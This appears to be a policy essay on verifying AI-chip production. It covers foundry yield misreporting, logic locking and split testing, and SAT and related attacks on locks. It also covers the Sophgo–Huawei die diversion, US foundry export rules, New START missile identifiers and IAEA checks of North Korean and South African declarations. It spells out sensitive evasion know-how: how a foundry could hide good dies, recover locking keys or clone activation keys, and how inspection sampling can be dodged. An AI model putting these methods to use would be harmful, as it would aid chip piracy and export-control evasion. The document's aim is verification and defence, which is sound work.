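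Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each, roughly the number that fit if each die is the size of a large AI processor. The true yield is 80%, so 480,000 of the 600,000 dies work. The foundry reports a yield of 77%, delivers 462,000 chips, and keeps the other 18,000 working chips, enough for 2,250 servers with eight accelerators each. It would have to process 375 extra wafers to make that many.

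The customer would have trouble noticing the unreported chips. An average wafer has 48 good dies, and the foundry reports about 46. The number of good dies varies by around three from one wafer to the next by chance alone, and it varies more in practice because defects cluster. Over thousands of wafers the chance variation averages out, but the customer still doesn't know what the true yield should be.

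Retesting some wafers would help if the foundry has reported a result for every die and the wafers are still whole. Suppose the foundry hid its 18,000 good dies on 900 wafers, 20 on each. A customer who picks 30 wafers at random has about a 6% chance of missing all 900 (0.91^30). The foundry must hand over its results before it learns which wafers the customer has picked. A few borderline dies will fail on one machine and pass on another, but the foundry would need to explain 20 on one wafer.

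After the test and assembly house cuts up the wafers, an investigator has to work from records, much as nuclear inspectors do when they reconstruct a state's past production.

| Record | Extra wafers | Good dies reported as faulty | Rejects sold instead of destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 375 more than ordered | Matches the order | Matches the order |
| Test logs | Results for wafers nobody ordered | Altered results, or tests too long for failures | Genuine failures |
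| Scrap returned to the customer | Matches the report | 18,000 dies short | Short by the number sold |
| Substrates and memory bought | Enough for 18,000 extra chips | Enough for 18,000 extra chips | Enough for the rejects sold |

The foundry can falsify its own log of wafer starts, but that log can be checked against the sales records of the company that supplied the blank wafers. Test logs are hard to alter convincingly. A tester usually stops testing a die at the first failure, so a good die spends longer on the machine than a bad one. Real failures also tend to cluster near scratches or the wafer's edge, so an employee who changed passes to failures at random would leave an unusual scatter of failures across the wafer.

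Purchases of parts are useful evidence because other companies keep the sales records. Each packaged chip needs a substrate, and an AI accelerator also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. At six stacks per accelerator, the 18,000 missing chips would need 108,000 stacks. However, a packaging company in another country could buy these parts, so the investigator would need the memory makers' sales records for all customers. A factory could also explain the entire gap as ordinary waste by claiming to spoil just under 4% of its parts. The foundry's own records help only if nobody has rewritten them, which is why there is a proposal that TSMC seal its production records.

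### Chips that need the designer's permission

Hardware metering is meant to make unreported chips useless rather than to find them. In schemes such as COMA, each chip leaves the production line locked and stays locked until the designer activates it. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) explains that the foundry can't unlock extra chips without the secret key.

*HOST 2015 paper and code online* credits the idea of locking a chip's logic to a 2008 paper by Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, "EPIC: Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits". EPIC adds gates to the circuit, each of which takes one bit of a secret key. An XOR gate passes its input through unchanged when the key bit is 0 and inverts it when the bit is 1. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) describes how the designer places these gates. The designer inserts an XOR gate on an ordinary wire for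 a key bit of 0, and replaces an inverter with an XOR gate for a key bit of 1. With the right key, the circuit works as before. The designer also uses some XNOR gates, which work the other way round, so the type of gate doesn't reveal the bit.

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. The designer chooses a random common key, which is the same for every chip of that design, and adds the key gates.
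2. The designer adds a random number generator, a decryption circuit and the designer's own public key to the layout, then sends the layout to the foundry without the common key.
3. When a finished chip first powers up, it generates its own key pair and burns it into its fuses.
4. The foundry reads out the chip's public key and sends it to the designer.
5. The designer encrypts the common key with the chip's public key and signs the result. This is the activation code.
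6. The chip checks the signature, decrypts the common key and applies it to the gates. The foundry can now test whether the circuit works.

An activation code made for one chip does not work in another, so the designer can count chips by counting requests for codes. Ten thousand wafers should produce no more than 600,000 requests, and each unaltered chip from an extra wafer would add one more. But EPIC does not prevent the foundry from misreporting the yield. The foundry needs codes before it can test the dies, so it can activate all 600,000, find 480,000 good ones, report only 462,000 and keep the other 18,000, which are already unlocked.

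The foundry might also attack the activation process. Within days of an early news report on EPIC, Koontz (2008), in *Unique locks on microchips could reduce hardware piracy*, objected that EPIC seemed to assume the pirate was outside the factory and the test facility. For example, the foundry could send the designer a laptop's public key, as in the OpenTitan example, and decrypt the common key. It still couldn't sign codes for other chips, but it could make new masks that feed the common key directly to the gates.

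An easier attack would be to tamper with the random number generator so that extra chips produce the same key pair as a chip the designer has already activated. One code would then activate all of them. The designer would see only one request, so checking for repeated public keys would not reveal the extra chips.

### Letting the designer judge the tests

*Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly* (Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor, 2013) describes a method in which the designer decides which dies have failed, instead of the foundry. The foundry still runs the tests, but the chip scrambles its test outputs, so the foundry cannot tell a pass from a failure by reading them. The designer verifies the results before supplying the key that makes the chip work correctly.

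In the example, the foundry submits results for 600,000 dies, and the designer issues keys for the 480,000 that pass. If the foundry falsifies the results of 18,000 good dies so that they appear to fail, the designer withholds their keys. The foundry can still lie about yield, but those dies stay locked. Withholding keys from failed dies also stops the foundry from selling real rejects, provided the lock cannot be bypassed.

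In *CSST*, Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014) develop the method further and also aim to keep improperly or insufficiently tested chips off the market. These chips can be dangerous even when nobody wants to hide them, because one that fails under heat might end up in a car or an aircraft.

The designer has to process results and send keys for every die, which adds work and slows production. Split testing also lets the designer control the count, so an arms inspector faces the same problem as with an owner that enrolls its own Caliptra chips. The designer could issue 480,000 keys and report only 462,000 to the inspector.

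### Attacks that recover the key

Hardware metering depends on keeping the locking key secret from a company that has the whole circuit layout. *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) presented an attack that can recover the key using a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true.

The attacker needs the locked circuit and one activated chip, which a foundry can buy once the product is on sale. The solver looks for an input on which two of the remaining possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker applies that input to the activated chip and discards every key that gives the wrong output. These steps repeat until no such input exists, at which point all the remaining keys make the circuit behave correctly.

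For a toy example, take a circuit that outputs 1 only when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. With two key gates, the locked version is

output = (*a* XOR *k*₁) AND (*b* XOR *k*₂)

The right key is *k*₁ = 0 and *k*₂ = 1. The attacker tries *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the activated chip returns 1. The other three keys would give 0, so this answer eliminates them. A 64-bit key has about 18 billion billion possible values, but if each answer eliminated half of the remaining values, 64 answers would be enough.

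Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues report in *Security analysis of Anti-SAT* that the attack breaks, within a few hours, all the locking methods that existed before it. Hu, Beerel and Nuzzo say that attacks of this kind can take seconds. They add that researchers mostly test attacks and defences on small benchmark circuits, so neither figure is a good guide to how long an attack would take on an AI accelerator with tens of billions of transistors. Multipliers, which fill much of an accelerator, are particularly hard for solvers. But if the designer locks only a few blocks of the chip, the attacker may be able to study those blocks separately.

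Defenders responded with circuits in which each answer eliminates very few keys. Anti-SAT makes the effort of the 2015 attack grow exponentially with the number of key gates, and a similar design called SARLock is meant to do the same. But a chip with a wrong key then gives wrong outputs for very few inputs. A foundry could load a random key and sell a chip that almost always works, and the rare errors might not matter much to a neural network.

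Designers can combine SARLock with older locking that produces more wrong outputs when the key is wrong. In *Double DIP*, Shen and Zhou attack this combination with inputs that each eliminate at least two wrong keys. These inputs target the older layer, because an input can eliminate only one wrong key from SARLock's layer. Once the attacker has found the older layer's key, the chip works on nearly every input. Yasin and colleagues found that an attacker can locate the block that Anti-SAT adds by looking for signals that almost always have the same value.

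Some attacks don't need an activated chip, so the foundry could run them on the layout, which it has months before anyone can buy the product. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* recovers key bits from the design alone. Designers normally let software simplify a circuit before they lock it, so the right key should produce a circuit that the software could have produced, while a wrong key often produces a less simplified one. The paper also proposes a form of locking with a mathematical proof of security. *Deceptive Logic Locking for Hardware Integrity Protection against Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) responds to attackers who train a model to guess key bits from the surrounding gates.

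The designer may also give the foundry useful clues. *Hardware Metering* notes that the owner of a design gives the foundry or assembly house all the test patterns. If the designer includes the correct responses, computed with the right key, each one is as useful to an attacker as a response from an activated chip. Split testing reduces this risk because the foundry does not need the correct responses.

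Whether logic locking can withstand attack was still unsettled in 2026. Pearce (2026), in *Reverse Engineering, Overbuilding, and Logic Locking*, teaches students three ways of attacking a lock: the SAT attack, the mining of test data, and a sensitisation attack, which uses inputs that carry a key bit to an output where the attacker can read it. No locking method has survived decades of public attack, as standard encryption has. A lock may still delay a foundry or make its fraud more expensive, but a registry that relied on locks alone would have no warning when someone broke one.

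The value of a recovered key also depends on how the designer activates the chips. *Deceptive Logic Locking for Hardware Integrity Protection against Machine Learning Attacks* describes a supply chain in which the foundry returns the chips and the designer writes the key into their memory. If all the chips use the same key, a foundry that recovers it can write it into the extra chips too. With EPIC, the foundry would also have to get around the signature check, perhaps with new masks. That is expensive, but the revenue from 18,000 AI accelerators might easily cover it.

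### Sophgo's order and Huawei's processors

Hardware metering offers no protection if the designer deceives the foundry. The United States has barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key computing die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. According to a letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Chinese design firm Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

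Moolenaar, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Huawei obtained "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), more cautiously says "potentially millions". The figure is plausible, because $500 million would buy 2.4 million dies if a wafer cost $10,000 and had 48 good dies. There would be fewer finished processors, since a 910C contains two computing dies. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC did not respond to requests for comment from the Reuters journalist Alexandra Alper when she wrote about Moolenaar's letter in August 2026.

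All of this could have happened even if TSMC counted correctly. A registry at the foundry could have listed every die with the right number and wafer position and still named Sophgo as the owner. A list-to-floor check at Sophgo might have exposed the diversion, because the dies would have been missing. TechInsights did something closer to a floor-to-list check when it started with a Huawei product and worked out who had made the die. With an ECID and TSMC's records, an investigator could have traced such a die to Sophgo's order.

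Tweakers, citing Reuters, reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery, that the US government later blacklisted Sophgo, and that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. In August 2026, Moolenaar still described a $1 billion penalty as possible.

### What foundries must now check

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Before then, Moolenaar writes, a front company could simply lie to a chipmaker about a chip's specifications and final user. The rule (Federal Register, 2025) offers foundries "objective, bright-line rules" for spotting risky orders and calls for closer vetting of new customers.

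The rule makes foundries and packaging companies presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the presumption covers chips made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced processes, or with non-planar transistors. An exporter could overcome it if BIS recognised the designer as "approved" or "authorized", if the foundry itself packaged the chip outside China and other restricted destinations and attested to certain facts about it, or if an approved packaging company made the attestation. Packaging matters because a foundry that ships bare dies cannot tell how many of them the customer will combine in one processor.

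WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes further vetting and reporting duties for foundries that export to authorized designers. Warren's letter refers to quarterly reports and customer-vetting forms. These documents give BIS its own record of who placed the orders, but a front company that places an order also supplies many of the answers on the vetting form.

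The rule was soon in doubt because its presumption relied on a worldwide licence requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that this had reopened the loophole Huawei used. Moolenaar called the position ambiguous and wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule on presumption. Both asked BIS for information, and Moolenaar urged it to state that the requirement remained in force.

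BIS replaced the missing requirement in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and leaves foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Exporting a covered chip to any country now requires a licence if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), which advises foundries to rescreen customers by location and by the headquarters of the ultimate parent company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the lost exemptions depend on the same two facts and that the rule took effect on 19 November.

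Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a designer can now qualify as authorized only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or certain countries that the US favours. Israel is not among them, so Israeli designers without approved status face immediate disruption. Sophgo, which is openly Chinese, could not qualify either. A front company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese parent still might, if the foundry believed the company's answers on the vetting form. However, the customer cannot withhold the chip's layout, so the foundry could compare each new design with those it had made for customers that have since come under a ban.

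## Missiles listed by identifier under START and New START

A chip company that relies on its foundry's production report is in much the same position as the United States and the Soviet Union were when they agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Each country knew how many it had, but had to start from the other's own count of its weapons. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) and its successor, New START, they kept a shared registry in which each side entered its own weapons and could check some of the other's entries. START I was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, with Russia and three other former Soviet republics taking the Soviet Union's place. New START was in force from February 2011 to February 2026.

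### Building the list

Each side began with a baseline declaration that gave the number and type of weapons at every declared base, factory and storage site. Under START I, inspectors then had a few months to visit the sites and compare the weapons with the declaration. New START had no separate baseline round and relied on its ordinary inspections, which could begin 60 days after the treaty took effect.

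After that, the owner had to report changes, such as moving a missile to another base or destroying it, usually within five days. It also sent a full update every six months. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* lists separate parts of the protocol for the data, for converting or eliminating weapons, for notifications and for inspections, so an entry had rules from its creation to its removal. An inspector could therefore work out in advance what should be at a site:

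expected items = last declared items + arrivals − departures − items eliminated

Suppose a storage site declares 12 missiles, then reports three arrivals, two departures and one elimination. An inspector would expect to find 12 missiles again and, with identifiers, would also know which 12. If the owner has secretly swapped one missile for another, the count will still be correct, but one identifier won't match the list.

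According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States and Russia collected most of their information by their own technical means, such as satellites, and used data exchanges and inspections to confirm it. How much they relied on each method differed between START and New START.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with identifiers | Missiles for mobile launchers | Every long-range missile and heavy bomber |
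| Main inspection quotas per year | 15 to check updated data, 10 to count warheads, 3 at former sites | 10 Type One, 8 Type Two |
| New mobile missiles | Inspectors stationed at the factory gate | Notice 48 hours before a missile leaves |
| Warheads | A set number for each missile type | The number actually on each missile |
| Flight-test data | Open sharing, with limited exceptions | Data on up to five tests a year |

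START I set a minimum warhead count for a new missile type based partly on the weight it could carry, according to the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation. New START instead counted the warheads on individual missiles, which changed the inspectors' job. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty's warhead inspections were meant to deter either side from loading a missile with more warheads than it had declared.

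The change at the factory gate matters more for a registry. Under START I, American inspectors lived beside the Russian plant at Votkinsk and could check large items as they came out, so a mobile missile could not easily leave the plant without being listed. New START replaced the inspectors with a notice from the missile's owner. It also dropped the right to inspect certain other plants for secret assembly of mobile missiles. The newer treaty thus required identifiers on more weapons but gave inspectors less chance of finding one that its owner had never listed.

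### What an inspector could read

Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the inspecting team flew to an agreed airport and had up to four hours after landing to name the site it wanted to inspect. The host then had to restrict the movement of weapons there. Type One inspections covered bases with deployed weapons, meaning those ready for use, and Type Two inspections covered sites with only non-deployed ones, such as missiles in storage.

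The inspected state applied each identifier itself, using its own technology, and could not change it afterwards. The identifier went on the missile's first stage and, if the missile was in a launch canister, on the canister too. A deployed missile's identifier also had to appear on or near its launcher. Inspectors could read an identifier only from a spot their escort chose.

During a Type Two inspection, inspectors could read the identifier of every non-deployed missile at the site, except those in certain test launchers. During a Type One inspection, they could do the same for non-deployed missiles, but at a missile base that might hold dozens of deployed missiles, they read the identifier of only the one they had picked for a warhead count.

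Inspectors could also confirm the type of weapon with a tape measure. Under the annex, a measured length or diameter could differ from the declared figure by up to 3%, or 60 centimetres on a 20-metre canister. At a silo, the escort took a satellite receiver from a sealed container and read the position with an inspector taking part. A reading that matched the declared coordinates was enough, even if it also matched those of a neighbouring silo. If no reading matched, the inspectors noted this in their report and continued the inspection.

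These checks cannot distinguish one missile from another of the same type. Only the identifier does that, and the annex does not require it to be hard to copy, so the host could have painted the same number on two missiles.

### Why the owner's own number is useful

An identifier assigned by the inspected state is valuable because it commits the state to a detailed account before the state knows which part inspectors will check. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, illustrate the difficulty of counting missiles without identifiers. Inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The state could have 120 missiles, or it could have 50 that it moved between sites. If each missile has a number and the state reports its moves, inspectors can rule out many of these possibilities.

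Suppose a state keeps an extra missile at base B. If the missile's number is not on the list, an inspector can expose it by reading the number once. If the missile carries the number of one listed at base A, an inspector at base B would notice that the number belongs elsewhere. The state could report that the missile from A had moved to B, but then the original at A would be in the wrong place.

A cheating state's best option is to copy a number already listed at base B and make sure inspectors never see both missiles. This is hard in a storage building, where inspectors read every number and the state has only hours to remove the duplicate. It is easier among deployed missiles, where inspectors read only one number. But an extra silo-based missile would need its own silo, which a satellite would probably see, so a mobile missile is a better candidate for a duplicate number. START I's negotiators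 seem to have recognised this when they gave identifiers only to mobile missiles.

The number on a canister is also weak evidence of what is inside. Fetter and Garwin warn that the owner of a tagged but unsealed canister can replace the permitted missile with an undeclared one, which can then enter an official repair depot. They suggest wrapping the canister in a mesh made from a single optical fibre, so that cutting it would interrupt a beam of light and leave a record. The annex's rules on identifiers require no such seal. The barcode on a chip's package has the same weakness if someone can put a different die inside.

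### A ban on untagged weapons

Fetter and Garwin wanted something stronger than a serial number. They observe that a complete ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a limit, because one sighting proves a violation. Under a limit of 500 missiles, a photograph of one missile doesn't prove a violation, since it could be one of the 500 allowed.

Their solution is to make exactly 500 tags and attach one to each permitted missile. This turns the limit on numbers into a ban on untagged missiles, so a missile without a tag is illegal wherever anyone sees it. Inspectors no longer need to count the whole force or visit every base on the same day. Doing so would require many inspectors and could reveal to an enemy where all the missiles were. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) makes the same argument for a planned agreement on conventional forces in Europe, which might have covered more than 140,000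 weapons in 21 countries.

The argument holds only if a cheat cannot give the extra missile a tag that looks valid. Fetter and Garwin therefore require that nobody can copy a tag or move it to another weapon without detection, and that nobody can make a reader register a tag that isn't there. One of their designs is an electronic tag with a list of secret numbers, which the monitoring side also holds. The tag transmits one number at each reading and then erases it, so the inspected state can listen to the whole exchange without learning the next number. Another design uses glitter in a layer of epoxy, which forms a pattern that nobody can reproduce.

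Attaching the tag to the right part is just as important. A permanent tag on a tank's fender is useless, because a crew can unbolt the fender and attach it to one tank after another as each is moved into hiding. Fetter and Garwin prefer the turret, which is valuable and hard to remove. They would include the time and place in the tag's response to guard against a relay, in which a false tag forwards the reader's query to a real tag elsewhere.

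New START's identifiers did not meet these requirements because the host country made them and could put the same one on two missiles. An unlisted number would still have proved a violation, but a competent cheater would not have used one. Inspectors were more likely to prove a violation by finding a number in the wrong place or on two missiles at once, and proving duplication would have required them to read the number on both missiles.

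The inspected state might refuse better tags if it suspects that they collect secrets or help an attacker find its missiles. Fetter and Garwin suggest supplying twice as many tags as needed and letting the host take apart a random half. Even tags checked this way may be too intrusive for nuclear warheads. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits Sandia National Laboratories' "Buddy Tag" from the early 1990s, which stays near a warhead without touching it. At a short-notice inspection, the host has to show a tag for each warhead at the site. Sensors in the tag are meant to detect whether someone brought it from another site after the inspectors gave notice.

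### Weapons at undeclared sites

Fetter and Garwin accept that tags cannot reveal a stockpile inspectors never see, but argue that tags make one expensive to keep. If inspectors check tags at every known factory, test range and repair depot, a country that cheats needs a second set of these facilities and staff who will keep quiet about them. Untested missiles are also less useful, and satellites can easily detect test flights. They add that the hidden stockpile would have to be a sizable fraction of the permitted one to matter militarily.

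This argument is persuasive for large missiles, which need crews and regular servicing, but less so for tanks. Fetter and Garwin point out that soldiers could train on tagged tanks while untagged ones stayed hidden until shortly before a war. An unregistered AI chip is more like a tank, because its owner can test it indoors and practice on a registered chip of the same model.

Fetter and Garwin also doubt that an inspector would ever photograph an untagged missile. The host controls access, and a host hiding such a missile would find an excuse to delay or refuse the inspection. The other side would then have only suspicious behaviour as evidence. They think tagging could even make violations harder to prove, if other governments came to accept only a missing tag as evidence.

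### How many readings are enough

Suppose there are *N* missiles at the sites open to inspection and *m* of them are unlisted. An inspector who picks one at random has a chance of *m*/*N* of finding an unlisted one, and a chance of 1 − *m*/*N* of missing. To miss with *n* readings, the inspector has to miss every time. If the sample is small compared with the whole force, the chance of finding at least one is therefore approximately

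P = 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*n*

If 2% of missiles are unlisted, 100 readings have a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, chance of finding at least one. This approximation treats each reading as a random draw from all *N* missiles, although an inspector would not read the same missile twice. For 1,000 missiles with 20 unlisted, the exact chance with 100 different missiles is slightly higher, at 88%. Reaching 95% by the formula takes 149 readings. If only 0.2% are unlisted, 100 readings have an 18% chance.

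Under New START, inspectors could read only ten deployed missiles a year, not 100, even if all ten Type One inspections went to missile bases and submarines. If 2% of deployed missiles were unlisted, ten readings chosen at random would have an 18% chance of finding one in a year, rising to 64% over five years if the violation continued. Inspectors would read many more non-deployed missiles, but those readings cannot expose an unlisted missile that is always on a launcher.

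Copied numbers are harder to find than unlisted ones. Suppose that the 20 extra missiles carry the numbers of 20 others at the same sites, so that each number looks correct by itself. An inspector can detect a copy only by reading both missiles in the pair. With 100 readings among 1,000 missiles, the chance of including a particular pair is about 1 in 100. The chance of catching at least one of the 20 pairs is 18%, compared with 88% when the extra missiles have unlisted numbers. Reading every missile at a site is therefore more effective against duplicates than scattering the same number of readings across the country.

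Fetter and Garwin work through a search of open country. They imagine 100 untagged mobile missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding each missile there. A particular missile thus has a 0.2% chance of discovery per inspection. With four inspections a year for two years, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^(100 × 8) ≈ 80%

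This figure assumes that the missiles are spread out independently. If the cheat parks all 100 inside a single inspection zone, inspectors will almost certainly find some of them when they search that zone, but they have only a 1% chance of choosing it each time. The chance of discovery over eight inspections then falls to about 8%.

In all these calculations, *N* includes only missiles that an inspector could have picked. If the 20 unlisted missiles are in a tunnel at an undeclared site, they have no chance of being sampled, even if inspectors read the identifier of every missile at the declared sites. New START has a smaller gap of the same kind at facilities with several separate inspection sites, where the annex exempts vehicles and canisters on the roads between sites until they arrive at the one under inspection. A missile that is left out of the baseline declaration and kept away from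 declared sites generates no notifications and causes no discrepancy in the totals. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty when a state's first declaration of its nuclear material is incomplete.

### The inspections stop

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, as the Russian International Affairs Council recounts, and never resumed. The two countries still extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). For the next two years they kept exchanging data that neither could check on site.

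In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing British and French nuclear weapons and Western policy on the war in Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia stopped data exchanges and consultations but promised to observe the treaty's main limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded with countermeasures, including withholding its own notifications about missiles and launchers.

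Russia gave political reasons for its refusal, which might have been the real ones, and the refusal did not show that it had any missiles over the limit. Fetter and Garwin had predicted this kind of ambiguity. Each side still had its last copy of the other's list, but that copy became less useful with every unreported move.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. President Donald Trump called it a good idea. But according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, he told the New York Times in January 2026 that if the treaty expired, it expired, and that the two countries would make a better agreement. New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*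 describes the American call for a replacement.

A few days later, Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*, 2026). On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, denied that there was any informal agreement to do so. RFE/RL's *New START* quotes him as saying that the United States was "no longer bound" by the limits. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two sides were not discussing the subject.

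Neither country is publicly known to have sent the other a list of missiles by identifier since the treaty expired. In November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Advance notice of missile launches may have continued after New START expired. On the day of the expiration, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both countries to keep exchanging these notices, according to TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*. A separate 1988 agreement, which did not expire with New START, also requires them. The notices help prevent either country from mistaking a test for an attack, but they do not list missiles that are not launched.

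## Checking nuclear declarations and warhead templates supplied by the other side

If a country left a missile out of its New START declarations, the missile could stay hidden unless an inspector came across it. Plutonium is much easier to hide, but making it leaves waste that inspectors can find and analyse. Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which then sends inspectors. Like anyone checking a chip registry, the inspectors have to decide whether the declaration is both correct and complete. Measuring the listed material tests whether the entries are correct, but not whether the country left anything out.

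### North Korea's undeclared plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it gave the IAEA an initial report, the baseline declaration of its nuclear sites and material. In it, North Korea declared less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had extracted the plutonium in 1990 from damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Nyongbyon, in a single operation at an unfinished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

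Inspectors could test this account because of the way plutonium forms. Uranium in a reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, and the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of that plutonium turns into heavier isotopes. Workers then dissolve the fuel and chemically separate the plutonium, leaving traces of it in the liquid waste. The product and waste from one batch should therefore contain the same mix of plutonium isotopes.

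The plutonium and waste samples did not match, and the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies to July 1992. In a statement to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993), IAEA Director General Hans Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analyses also suggested that it had extracted plutonium several times instead of once.

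The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, because a batch that yields a gram can have the same mix of isotopes as one that yields a kilogram. The agency could say only that the undeclared amount might be "grams or kilograms". A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, so the inspectors looked for the waste, whose volume would have been a better guide to the amount. Blix said that extracting a kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared plutonium would account for less than 20 cubic metres, while an undeclared 10 kilograms would have left 2,000.

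In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials visit one of two sites of interest at Nyongbyon, a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Their hosts said it had one storey, and the officials saw some military equipment but nothing nuclear. Satellite pictures taken during construction had shown a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, with a layout that suggested waste disposal. Later pictures showed the second site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs.

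North Korea refused to let the agency take samples at either place, saying that both were military sites and objecting to the agency's use of information from a third party. In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, which it had never done for an undeclared site. The next month North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors found the country "in non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement". The board also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material", but it did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium to weapons.

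### Estimating what a reactor has produced

Inspectors could have settled part of the dispute by sampling the fuel still in the reactor. If North Korea had removed only some damaged rods, most of the others should have been there since the reactor started up in 1986, and their composition would reflect years of use. Much younger fuel would mean the operators had replaced the original rods, which could have yielded kilograms of plutonium. But rods near the centre absorb more neutrons than those at the edge, so inspectors also needed to know where in the reactor each sampled rod had been. *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that Blix warned in May 1994 that his inspectors had not been able to take samples properly. The agency was days from losing its ability to verify whether North Korea had diverted plutonium from the reactor.

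Investigators can also sample a reactor's permanent parts, which its operator cannot easily replace. The Nyongbyon reactor contains graphite, and graphite contains small impurities that absorb neutrons. If one isotope of an impurity absorbs them readily, the fraction left after years of operation is approximately

fraction left = e^(−σΦ)

Here σ measures how readily the isotope absorbs neutrons, and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each unit of area. Nobody recorded how much of the impurity was originally present, so an investigator compares two isotopes of the same element, whose natural ratio is known. Solving for Φ at several points gives the reactor's total exposure, and a computer model converts this into an estimate of all the plutonium the reactor has made.

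Each step adds error. The samples cover only a few points, and the model needs details of the fuel and past operation that may come from the state under inspection. The error in kilograms matters more than the percentage. For a reactor that made 40 kilograms of plutonium, an estimate accurate to within 5% leaves 2 kilograms in doubt, which is less than most bombs need. For a programme that made 1,000 kilograms, it leaves 50, enough for ten bombs at 5 kilograms each. Even the smaller error would be too large to settle a dispute over tens of grams. The method also can't show where the plutonium went.

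North Korea never gave the IAEA the access it needed. GAO's *IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998) reported that the country still refused environmental sampling at some facilities, and that verifying its first declaration would be complex and time-consuming. Ten years after the declaration, the IAEA (2002) still could not verify that it was correct and complete.

### South Africa's production records

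South Africa let inspectors visit every site they asked to see, although it had more to hide than North Korea had declared. It had built six nuclear weapons and the uranium core of a seventh. Before its inspection agreement took effect in September 1991, it dismantled them, melted down their highly enriched uranium (HEU) and returned the metal to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. Its initial report listed nuclear material but did not disclose that some had come from bombs. According to a recollection on a training site run by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the inventory was some hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium.

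The IAEA had to work out whether South Africa's enrichment plants could have produced more. Enrichment divides uranium into a small product rich in uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and a much larger quantity of depleted uranium. The process neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amounts should balance:

U-235 in the feed = U-235 in enriched uranium + U-235 in depleted uranium + losses

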